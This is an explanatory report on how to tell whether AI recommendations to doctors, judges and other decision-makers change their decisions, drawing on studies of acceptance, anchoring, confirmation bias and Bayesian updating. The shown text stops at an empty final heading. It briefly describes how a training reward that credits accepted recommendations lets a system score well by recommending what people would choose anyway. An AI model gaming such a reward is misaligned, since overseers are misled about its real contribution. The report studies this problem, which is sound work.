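# Crediting AI recommendations that decision-makers would have chosen anyway

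## What does it mean that someone would have chosen the same thing anyway?

Doctors, judges and hiring managers increasingly see a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they make a decision. People who evaluate these systems often measure how often decision-makers follow the recommendation and how well those cases turn out. Both measures include cases where the decision-maker had already settled on the recommended option. The recommendation changed nothing in those cases, but the record looks the same as if it had changed the decision and produced the good result. A system can therefore score well by recommending what people would have chosen anyway.

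### Acceptance and influence

In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) had 22 physicians choose an antidepressant for three fictional patients, first from the patient's file alone and then again with decision-support software. One patient, Emma, has moderate to severe depression and worries about weight gain and sexual side effects. The software displayed invented but realistic odds for five drugs. For Emma, sertraline had the highest chance of remission, 46%, with a 25% risk of sexual dysfunction, while bupropion had a 39% chance of remission and a 5% risk of sexual dysfunction. Two of the three versions of the software also ranked the drugs.

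Suppose a doctor reads Emma's file, settles on bupropion, opens the software and finds bupropion at the top of the list. The doctor prescribes it and Emma recovers. One physician in the study described a similar experience: "It confirmed the decision I had in mind".

Bupropion was this doctor's *initial judgment*, meaning what the decision-maker would choose without the recommendation, whether or not anyone recorded it. There was *agreement* because the recommendation matched the initial judgment. There was also *acceptance*, which means that the final decision matched the recommendation, whatever the reason.

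Suppose a second doctor had picked sertraline, saw the same ranking and prescribed bupropion. This is a *switch*, in which the decision-maker drops the initial judgment and takes the recommendation. A third doctor who sticks with sertraline makes an *override*, a final decision that differs from the recommendation. The first two doctors look identical in a log of recommendations and prescriptions, though the software influenced only the second. A fourth doctor might drop sertraline for escitalopram after seeing the side-effect figures. The log would show this as an override, even though the software changed the prescription.

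A recommendation's *contribution* is the outcome with it minus the outcome the same case would have had without it. For the first doctor, the contribution is zero however well Emma does, because she gets bupropion either way. For the second, it is Emma's result on bupropion minus the result she would have had on sertraline, which can be negative.

Decision-makers often keep their initial choice after receiving advice. The physicians in the antidepressant study changed their drug in 15.8% to 33.3% of cases, depending on the version of the software, so at least two thirds of the initial choices stood. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians chose doses before and after seeing an AI recommendation in 228 simulated cases, and changed the prescription in 46% of them. In *The Impact of Machine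 Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, physicians already recommended advance care planning (talking through the care a patient would want if gravely ill) in 81.7% of cases, and seeing a model's estimate of the patient's risk of dying changed 1.3% of recommendations. An adviser that recommended planning for every patient would have matched these physicians' initial choices about four times out of five.

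An unchanged decision does not prove that the decision-maker agreed with the AI. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation across 16 Kenyan clinics, clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. A clinician may leave a note unchanged because the advice matched it or because the advice did not seem worth acting on.

### Potential decisions

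Statisticians have a notation for "what would have happened otherwise", and it carries over to decisions. Write D(r) for the choice a person makes on seeing recommendation r, and D(none) for the choice the same person makes in the same case without advice. D(none) is the initial judgment. Agreement means D(none) = r, and acceptance means D(r) = r. A switch needs both D(r) = r and D(none) ≠ r. If Y(d) is the outcome that follows from choosing d, the contribution is

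Y(D(r)) − Y(D(none)),

which is zero whenever the two decisions are the same.

That last step assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, state this assumption and note where it fails, for instance when advice changes the effort or timing with which someone carries out the same choice. They also point out that the absence of a recommendation can be informative. If a system that usually makes recommendations makes none, a manager may infer something from that and decide differently from a manager who has no system.

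McLaughlin and Spiess use the running example of a manager who either hires or rejects an applicant. The algorithm can recommend hiring, recommend rejection or make no recommendation, so each manager has three potential decisions about each applicant, one for each case. That makes eight possible patterns, which they sort into four response types. The table uses "follow" for the type they call "comply", and its last column adds what happens when the algorithm recommends hiring.

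| Response type | If advised to reject | With no advice | If advised to hire | Result of advice to hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | hire | hire | hire | accepted, no effect |
| Ignore | reject | reject | reject | overridden, no effect |
| Follow | reject | hire | hire | accepted, no effect |
| Follow | reject | reject | hire | accepted, a switch |
| Defy | hire | hire | reject | overridden, decision changed |
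| Defy | hire | reject | reject | overridden, no effect |
| Change | reject | hire | reject | overridden, decision changed |
| Change | hire | reject | hire | accepted, a switch |

People of the "change" type reverse their own choice whenever they receive a recommendation, whatever it is. McLaughlin and Spiess exclude both this type and the defiers by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that a recommendation can move a person towards the recommended option but never away from it. They argue that the excluded behaviour makes sense only if the algorithm is badly designed or the manager has perverse incentives. The assumption is convenient and probably fair for most tools, but there may be exceptions, since some professionals react badly to being told what to do.

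Under monotonicity, a manager who accepts a recommendation to hire fits one of three patterns. In one, the recommendation changed the manager's decision. In the other two, the manager already wanted to hire, and would have either followed or ignored a recommendation not to hire. Nothing in the record distinguishes these last two patterns.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The researchers computed the recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge only in a randomly chosen subset. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% of the time when they did not. The net movement towards the recommendation was therefore 5.6 percentage points (standard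 error 2.0), much less than the 75.5% alone might suggest. If monotonicity holds, meaning that seeing the recommendation never moved a judge away from it, 5.6% is also the share of cases in which seeing it changed the decision, and about 93 of every 100 acceptances would have happened without the judge seeing it. The trial also found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy.

The same algebra shows which cases should matter to someone designing an adviser. In McLaughlin and Spiess's decomposition, the value of a set of recommendations equals the value of the choices people would make without advice, plus the gains from applicants hired because of the advice, minus the gains lost from those rejected because of it. Applicants whose outcome the advice doesn't change add nothing to its benefit. McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants, who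 knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good hires, and participants knew it. Without advice, participants decided correctly 69.5% of the time. An algorithm tuned to be right as often as possible on its own raised that to 76.2%. A second algorithm, built by leaving out the engineers and concentrating on applicants about whom participants were unsure, raised it to 81.6%.

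### Splitting the usual table

Studies of AI advice commonly sort cases into a two-by-two table. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, sorts them by whether the participant followed or overrode the advice and whether the advice was correct. Following correct advice is called "correct adherence" and counts as a good outcome. This category includes both the first doctor, who would have been right without the software, and the second, who would have made a mistake without it.

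Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found the field split on this point. Ten used a scheme that counts a case as appropriate reliance when the person's initial decision, the AI's recommendation and the final decision were all right. Another ten used a newer scheme that marks such cases "not applicable", because nobody can tell whether the person judged the advice well or just already agreed with it. The names of the measures add to the confusion, since the review uses "agreement fraction" for what this report calls acceptance, the share of final decisions that match the AI. The "switch fraction" divides switches by the number of cases in which the person initially disagreed, so cases of agreement cannot inflate it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise counts reliance only where the initial decision and the recommendation differed.

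In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) take the ordinary grid of right and wrong diagnoses and split each cell in two, according to what the clinician would have concluded unaided. They call the result a *counterfactual outcomes matrix*. In it, a cancer found with AI help is counted as either one the clinician would have found anyway or one the clinician would have missed. They fill the matrix with illustrative probabilities, shown here as patients per 1,000.

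| | "Cancer" with AI and without | "Cancer" only with AI | "Cancer" only without AI | "No cancer" with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has cancer (200) | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| Patient has no cancer (800) | 90 | 70 | 90 | 550 |

With the AI, the clinician finds 160 of the 200 cancers (135 + 25), a sensitivity of 80%. Without it, the clinician finds 145 (135 + 10), or 72.5%. Among the 800 healthy patients, the clinician correctly clears 640 with the AI (550 + 90) and 620 without it (550 + 70), so specificity rises from 77.5% to 80%. The 135 cancers found either way and the 550 healthy patients cleared either way cancel out. The whole gain in sensitivity comes from the 25 cancers found because of the AI, minus the 10 missed because of it, and the whole gain in specificity comes from the 90 false alarms avoided, minus the 70 created.

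A scorekeeper who counts correct final diagnoses would credit the AI-assisted clinic with 800. Of these, 685 would have been correct anyway. The AI rescued 115 and spoiled 80 others, which leaves a net contribution of 35 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The numbers are invented, but the cancellation holds for any numbers: the 805 patients whose diagnosis stayed the same cannot add to the difference or subtract from it. (Lehner and Yeo go on to price the blame that falls on clinicians in the changed cells, a separate calculation.)

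The matrix does not include the AI's recommendations. The 30 cancers missed either way may include some that the AI flagged and the clinician dismissed. Calculating acceptance rates would require splitting each cell further by what the AI recommended.

### What nobody gets to see

Such a matrix is difficult to fill in from real cases because we can observe at most one of the potential outcomes for any individual, and the rest are missing data. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a doctor either sees the recommendation for Emma or does not. If the doctor sees it, we can record D(r) but never observe D(none).

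Asking for the initial judgment first, as the antidepressant and intensive-care studies did, comes close to capturing both. Many tools, however, present the recommendation at the start. Lehner and Yeo write that to give an unaided judgment after that, the clinician would have to forget the evidence of cancer that the AI had just pointed out, which they call "clearly impractical". With chatbots, there is often no point at which anyone could ask for the user's initial judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts a conversation as having led to an action the user regrets only if the user explicitly connects the action to something the AI said. It excludes actions taken before the conversation.

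Recording someone's initial judgment does not always make it possible to measure the influence of advice. Festor and colleagues used a standard formula for doses, which divides the physician's change in dose by the difference between the initial dose and the advised one. When the advice matches the initial dose, that difference is zero and the formula is undefined.

A second gap concerns outcomes. Even if the second doctor's initial choice of sertraline is on file, Emma took bupropion, so nobody will learn how she would have done on sertraline. Researchers call a common form of this gap *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where past decisions hide some of the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict. Ben-Michael and colleagues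 explain that if a judge imposes cash bail, no one can observe whether the same person would have committed a crime after release without it. Similarly, in medicine, a patient who isn't sent for the definitive test may never get a definitive diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on the resulting bias back to 1983.

When the initial judgment is known and the decision stayed the same, the recommendation's contribution is zero, so the missing outcome doesn't matter. But when the decision changed, the contribution depends on that missing outcome. In some settings it can still be determined. For example, whether a tumour is present doesn't depend on what the radiologist wrote, and a later biopsy may settle the question. In other settings, the contribution has to be estimated by comparing many cases, as in the bail trial, which withheld recommendations at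 random.

These gaps carry over into an AI system when developers turn such records into a training reward. A *reward* is a number that a scoring rule gives to each of a model's outputs. Over many examples, training adjusts the model's internal settings to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the rule gives one point for an accepted recommendation with a good outcome, the model gets one point whether the doctor had already chosen bupropion or switched to it, and training makes the same adjustment in both cases.

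## Do people follow advice more when it matches what they already think?

People end up with the recommended option more often when it matches their initial judgment, in large part because they can do so just by keeping that judgment. A judge who never reads the recommendations still "accepts" 100% of those that match their decision and 0% of those that don't. A judge who follows every recommendation accepts 100% of both. The gap between the two rates therefore measures how often people refuse to switch when the advice disagrees, not how they treat advice that agrees.

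People may accept advice uncritically because it fits their intuition, or dismiss it without due consideration because it doesn't. Health Education England's guidance on clinical reasoning and decision-making, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, calls these confirmation bias and rejection bias in clinicians using AI. *When two wrongs don't make a right* reports confirmation bias among 28 pathology experts when the AI's advice mirrored a flawed human judgment. A related term, *selective adherence*, means following advice more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. To demonstrate any of these effects, researchers have to find a pattern that would not appear if decision-makers never read the advice.

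### Police officers and psychologists

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, tested 124 Dutch street-level police officers with a realistic mock-up of a system that advises on fencing off the area of a crime. The officers worked through three similar scenarios, which gave 294 observations. The researchers varied whether the recommendation matched the officers' intuitive professional judgment and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their judgment. Explanations did not affect their trust. The researchers concluded that confirmation bias described the results better than blind deference to the computer, which they had expected might occur, as it sometimes does in aviation and health care.

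Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied how psychologists use AI in triage, which means deciding how urgently patients need care and what kind. Psychologists read written cases along with the output of a mock AI system, and different participants saw different versions. Those whose AI recommendation matched expert judgment trusted it more and were more likely to accept it.

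A judge who read none of the recommendations would also appear to accept matching advice more often, so the higher acceptance in both results is weak evidence of a behavioural effect. The higher trust ratings are more informative, because people who paid no attention to a recommendation would have no reason to rate it higher when it matched their view. It is harder to say whether the extra trust was a mistake.

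### A school board and a scandal

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports the most detailed experiments on selective adherence. Dutch citizens acted as members of a school board and chose which of three new teachers would lose her job. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. All participants read that the score was 95% accurate, but some read that an algorithm had produced it and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

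Study 1, with 605 participants, found no sign of *automation bias*, undue deference to a machine despite other evidence. Only 11.5% of participants dropped the lowest-scoring teacher when an algorithm supplied the score, compared with 11.9% when consultants did. About four in five followed the written evaluation instead.

Study 2, with 904 participants, also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname. For others, she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background, who often face negative stereotypes in the Netherlands. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score and dropped the teacher when she was called El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch name. The odds of following the score were 1.50 times as high for El Amrani.

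That result rests on 47 people in one group and 35 in the other. It passed the one-sided test that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered in advance (p = 0.042), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.95 to 2.40, which includes no effect. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Their rate rose from 6.2% to 12.9%, while the rate among those who thought an algorithm had produced it rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. The difference between these two increases could easily be chance (p = 0.147), but the evidence for selective adherence to algorithms in particular is still thin.

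Study 3 repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, and the result reversed. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0% followed the score when it counted against El Amrani and 8.3% when it counted against a teacher with a Dutch name, an odds ratio of 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.91). The civil servants also followed an algorithm less often than they followed consultants (4.8% compared with 8.6%).

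Between the two studies, the Netherlands went through the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag benefit applicants as high risk, with nationality as one of its criteria. Employees then checked the flagged cases by hand. According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. Officials wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary report appeared in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the civil servants took the survey that February. A third of the civil servants named the scandal as an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

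Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants alert to discrimination. They doubt that professional training protected the officials from prejudice, because other researchers have found discrimination among trained officials too. They also consider that the civil servants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially on a survey panel with links to the government. The scandal is a plausible explanation, but it remains a conjecture because study 3 changed both the kind of participant and the date, and no group of civil servants took the survey before the scandal.

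Even study 2 doesn't show whether the score influenced participants' decisions. Every participant saw scores, and El Amrani always had the lowest one. The study didn't measure how often participants would have dropped El Amrani without seeing scores. If some were already inclined to do so, they accepted advice they agreed with, and the score may not have persuaded them. The experiment shows that participants treated the two teachers unequally, which matters in its own right, but prejudice could have caused this without the advice.

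Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review laboratory studies by Green and Chen (2019) that compared predictions of reoffending made with and without a risk score, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the advice. Participants followed the score more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

### When people change their answers

Recording people's answers before and after advice lets researchers measure directly what changed. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, did this with crowdworkers who identified art periods, cities, sarcasm and income levels. Participants answered on a slider running from certainty in one label to certainty in the other, saw the advice and answered again. They were much less likely to move the slider noticeably when the advice agreed with them, partly because someone already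 at the end of the slider cannot go further. Agreeing advice also tended to make people more certain of their original answer. The researchers saw the same pattern in 37 dermatologists who judged from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion, and the more experienced dermatologists changed their answers less often.

In both groups, people who were more confident at the start changed less. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and then revealed the AI's answer. Their analysis covered only the 206 cases where the two answers differed. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). Students switched 81.8% of the time at the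 lowest confidence level and 35.9% at the highest.

This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, but the pattern cannot be an arithmetic artifact, because all 206 cases began with a disagreement. Cohen and colleagues don't call the pattern a bias, and they point out that resisting the AI helps when it is wrong and hurts when it is right. Their percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements, slightly more than half, although they had told students it was right about 76% of the time. Disagreements with an adviser tend to include a large share of its mistakes, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether to switch to its answer.

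### The case for discounting advice that disagrees

People with good information of their own should give less credence to a recommendation that conflicts with it. Suppose a radiologist is 90% sure that a scan is clear, but an AI flags a cancer. The AI is right 75% of the time, on cancers and clear scans alike, and its mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how sure the radiologist should now be. The radiologist starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the scan is clear. The AI is three times as likely to flag a scan with cancer as one without, so the odds fall to 3 to 1. The radiologist should still be 75% sure that the scan is clear and should override the AI. A colleague who began only 60% sure would end at 33% and should accept the AI's recommendation.

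Bayes' rule also supports trusting advice more when it matches one's own view. If the AI had called the scan clear, the first radiologist's odds would have risen to 27 to 1. To the radiologist, that recommendation would have a 96% chance of being right, compared with 25% for the cancer flag. The police officers and psychologists who trusted matching recommendations more may have been reasoning this way.

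It can also be sensible for a radiologist to pay less attention to advice that matches their own view. If close reading showed that the advice was worthless, they would usually still hold their original view. Close reading of advice that contradicts their view is more likely to change what happens to the patient.

Decision-makers often know things that the algorithm doesn't. In *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether the authorities should intervene in a family. Caseworkers disregarded middling risk scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own decision, they were unlikely to change the decision, and they said that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and certain risk factors and lacked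 knowledge of the context. Eiermann and colleagues describe this as rationalizing, and some of it probably was. But an algorithm working from past records may lack context that a caseworker has, and the transcripts cannot show whether the caseworkers' objections were correct.

The defence depends on how good the decision-maker's own judgment is. A radiologist who feels 90% sure but is right in only 60% of such cases won't switch to the AI's answer, although they should.

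### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment that lets us check whether people follow advice more when it matches what they already think. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unknown process behind the AI's advice.) In the experiment, 377 US residents each saw 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. An AI assistant then predicted whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

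Advice that agreed with what participants already thought had almost no effect. When they already put the probability of "over 21" above about 62%, hearing "more likely over 21" did not change their beliefs on average. Under Bayes' rule, with the AI's actual error rates, a belief of 70% would have risen to 87%. Advice that disagreed with participants had a larger effect, especially on those who had seemed nearly certain. Among participants who started at 10% or below, the average belief rose from 2.5% to 31.8% after they heard "more likely over 21". Under Bayes' rule, it would have risen only to about 7%.

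This does not fit the usual idea of confirmation bias, in which agreeing advice strengthens people's views and disagreeing advice has little effect. But because 31.8% is still below half, a participant with that belief who had to make a yes-or-no decision would treat the person as under 21, and the decision would be logged as an override. Acceptance rates can therefore miss a large change in belief that doesn't change the decision.

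Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule called *weighted inertial updating* describes how people respond on average well. Under this rule, people keep their belief if it is already on the recommended side of 50%. Otherwise, they move part of the way towards 50%, by an estimated little over half the distance. The rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in people's answers, compared with 42% for a version of Bayes' rule that allows people to overweight or underweight the evidence. In its strict form, the rule allows advice to weaken an opinion but never reverse it. A more flexible version that allows reversals captured 95%, though the Bayesian model fitted about a third of participants better.

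Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more often. If a belief above 50% counts as a judgment of "over 21", their initial judgments were right 61.8% of the time and their final ones 66.2%, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Their initial judgments agreed with the AI in 62.5% of cases, which implies that the AI was right in roughly 69% of the disagreements. Copying the AI every time would have raised their accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, instead of the 4.4 they gained. Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how accurate the AI was and that it did better than most humans, but this group's final judgments were no more accurate than the other half's.

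So if the Bayesian defence requires people to know how good their own judgment is, it fails for these participants as a group. A weaker version might hold, because participants who were more confident in their initial beliefs gave the AI less weight, and those who thought the AI more accurate gave it more, both in the direction Bayes' rule recommends. Part of their mistake may have come from overrating their own judgment rather than from any special resistance to being contradicted.

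Another difficulty with using Bayes' rule as a yardstick is that the figures above assume the AI's mistakes are unrelated to what the participant saw in the photograph. Kovach and colleagues show that without this assumption, a suitable pattern of shared mistakes can make almost any change of belief consistent with Bayes' rule. The exception is a belief of exactly 0% or 100%, which can never change under the rule, yet participants often moved a long way from these extremes. However, some people who drag a slider to zero may only mean "very unlikely".

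### Which designs can tell bias from good judgment?

The table sorts the designs by whether they can separate persuasion from arithmetic and bias from sensible discounting.

| What researchers compare | Can it separate persuasion from arithmetic? | Can it separate bias from sensible discounting? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of agreeing and disagreeing advice | No | No | Selten and colleagues; Bashkirova and Krpan |
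| Trust in agreeing and disagreeing advice | Yes, since ignoring the advice would not raise trust | No, since Bayes' rule also predicts more trust | Selten and colleagues; Bashkirova and Krpan |
| Acceptance when only an irrelevant detail changes, such as a name | No, without a group that gets no advice | No, since prejudice may act without the advice | Alon-Barkat and Busuioc |
| Switching at different levels of confidence, after recorded disagreement | Yes | Only with accuracy at each level of confidence | Cohen and colleagues |
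| Beliefs before and after advice of known accuracy | Yes | Yes, given an assumption about shared mistakes | Kovach and colleagues |

Adding a group that receives no advice would fix the experiment with teachers' names. Researchers could then see whether the score changes decisions more for one teacher than for the other. If the name carries no information about teaching, a larger effect for El Amrani would be hard to defend as good judgment. A participant might still be applying Bayes' rule correctly to a prejudiced starting belief, because the rule governs how people revise their beliefs and puts almost no limits on what they believe at the start.

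The puzzle experiment lacks a comparison of how often students and the AI were right, at each level of student confidence, when they disagreed. Students who gave a confidence of 5 declined the AI's answer in 64% of disagreements, which was wise only if they were right more often than the AI in those cases. Cohen and colleagues adjusted their analysis for whether each answer was correct, but this doesn't show whether declining was wise, because students had to decide without knowing who was correct. They have released the data for individual participants, so someone could make the comparison, although 206 cases spread over five confidence levels would give rough answers. Committing to an answer first may also make people cling to it, in which case the experiment would have recorded more resistance to the AI than occurs in ordinary use.

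### Choosing whom to ask

People who wanted only confirmation would pick advisers who share their conclusions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 121 people in the US and UK. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then considered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. Another recommended it because it would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend includes not overextending oneself.

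Participants said which of three advisers they would want to ask about a similar decision. The most popular, with 40% of choices, was the adviser who appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of the option they favoured. The adviser who matched both their values and their favoured option got 31%, and the one who matched only the option got 29%. Random choice would have given each adviser about 33%, so the preference for dissent is modest, but it counts against simple confirmation-seeking.

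The preference for the dissenting adviser did not carry over to new tasks. When participants chose an adviser to consult about a new problem, to draft a message or to act for them, the balance between the dissenting adviser and the fully matching one shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the matching one, and no adviser was clearly ahead. The share of choices for no adviser ranged from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting an adviser act. People may welcome a different opinion when they make the decision themselves but want more agreement when they hand it over. However, the new tasks also differed in other ways, and participants chose without seeing what the advisers would recommend.

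Park and colleagues inferred participants' favoured option from the questionnaire rather than asking what they would have done. Someone who values caring for others might still have planned to stay home, and the adviser labelled as dissenting would then have agreed with them.

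## Can anyone tell afterwards whether the advice changed the decision?

Often nobody can tell, because people can absorb early advice into what they think of as their own judgment. Suppose a doctor opens the software before reading Emma's file, sees bupropion ranked first, and reads the file with bupropion in mind. The doctor prescribes it and later says, sincerely, that it was the obvious choice. The ranking may have caused the whole decision, yet the doctor remembers agreeing with it. A log of accepted recommendations mixes cases like this one, where the AI may deserve all the credit, with cases where it deserves none.

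### Anchoring

Psychologists use the term *anchoring* for the influence that a value or answer seen first has on a later judgment. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, recounts a demonstration that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number. People who saw 10 then estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, but an AI's recommendation usually carries information, so it is harder to say how much influence it should have.

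AI advice can strongly influence even professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Unless those 12 mammograms were far harder than the rest, the suggestions must have changed many of the ratings, but the ratings alone don't show which ones.

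### Deliberately wrong predictions

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people move further from an AI's answer when they have more time. The researchers asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using details such as absences and weekly study hours, with an AI's prediction on the screen. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and had them practise first on 15 examples chosen to match that figure. For the 36 test trials, the researchers flipped eight of the AI's correct predictions, so its accuracy was only 58.3%.

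Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each trial. On the flipped trials, they disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other trials, they disagreed about 10% of the time at every time limit.

Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time weakens anchoring, but nobody in this experiment made predictions without the AI. On flipped trials, anyone who disagreed with the AI was right, so extra time might have increased disagreement by helping people to be right, whether or not the AI had anchored them. The trend was also barely distinguishable from zero (1 percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8).

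Their second experiment, with 479 workers, is more useful here because one group worked without the AI. On trials where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, this group got 61.8% right and made the same mistake as the AI on the other 38.2%. A group that saw the AI's predictions, and had the same 25 seconds for these trials, got 37.5% right and repeated the AI's mistake on 62.5%. If seeing a prediction never pushed anyone away from it, the AI caused about two in five of the mistakes this second group shared with it, and people would have made the rest anyway.

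Collins objects to calling this behaviour anchoring bias. The workers had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, and their practice trials confirmed this, so they had good reason to follow it. The groups that followed fewer wrong predictions also followed fewer right ones, and overall accuracy was about the same in every group. Collins also points out that the researchers neither registered their analysis in advance nor published their data.

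Collins is right to object to the word "bias". Workers who were right about 60% of the time on their own had good reason to defer to an adviser they believed was right 85% of the time. The researchers made that belief false. But the objection doesn't affect who or what should get credit for the answer. Whether a worker followed the AI sensibly or carelessly, the answer would have been different without it, and contribution measures that difference.

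### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

Another way to detect influence is to vary whether people see the advice before or after giving their own answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight gave a provisional reading, which they could revise after seeing the output.

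The final readings matched the AI on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the provisional-reading group. Both figures are high partly because most of the possible findings were absent, and neither the AI nor the radiologists marked them. The AI-first group reported 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, and the provisional-reading group reported 65%.

The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just below and just above that threshold should look much alike to a radiologist, apart from the flag, so comparing them gives a sharper test. The AI-first group reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. In the provisional-reading group, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. That group rarely revised anything after seeing the flags, so most of its jump probably reflects differences between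 the findings themselves. The extra 13 points in the AI-first group are a rough measure of how much the flag affected what radiologists reported.

Radiologists in the provisional-reading group changed only 70 of their 10,560 readings, and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Nearly all of their 89% agreement with the AI therefore existed before they saw its output. The AI-first group agreed with the AI 91% of the time, but nobody can tell how much of that agreement came from the AI, because these radiologists saw its output before giving a reading. They said the AI had been useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% in the other group, although with so few people this difference could be chance (p = 0.11).

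The 70 changes may understate how often the AI would change decisions in ordinary use, because people who have committed to an answer tend to stick to it. More recent experiments have found that people revise more often than these radiologists did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and moved further under time pressure. *First Impressions* (2026), on AI summaries of user reviews, reports a pattern closer to the radiologists'. The summaries swayed people most when people read them before the reviews, and often changed nothing when people had already read the reviews.

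Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomized trial in which 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customized chatbot. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who saw it second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The trial has no such count for the physicians who saw it first, because nobody recorded what they thought beforehand.

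In this trial, the physicians' answers also influenced the chatbot's. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the chatbot had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the chatbot's analysis 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. If the AI has been given a physician's judgment, recording that judgment first doesn't guarantee that later agreement comes from two independent opinions.

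Advice that comes before a decision may not influence it either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists reviewing a first opinion had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong one when it came from an AI rather than a colleague.

### Asking people afterwards

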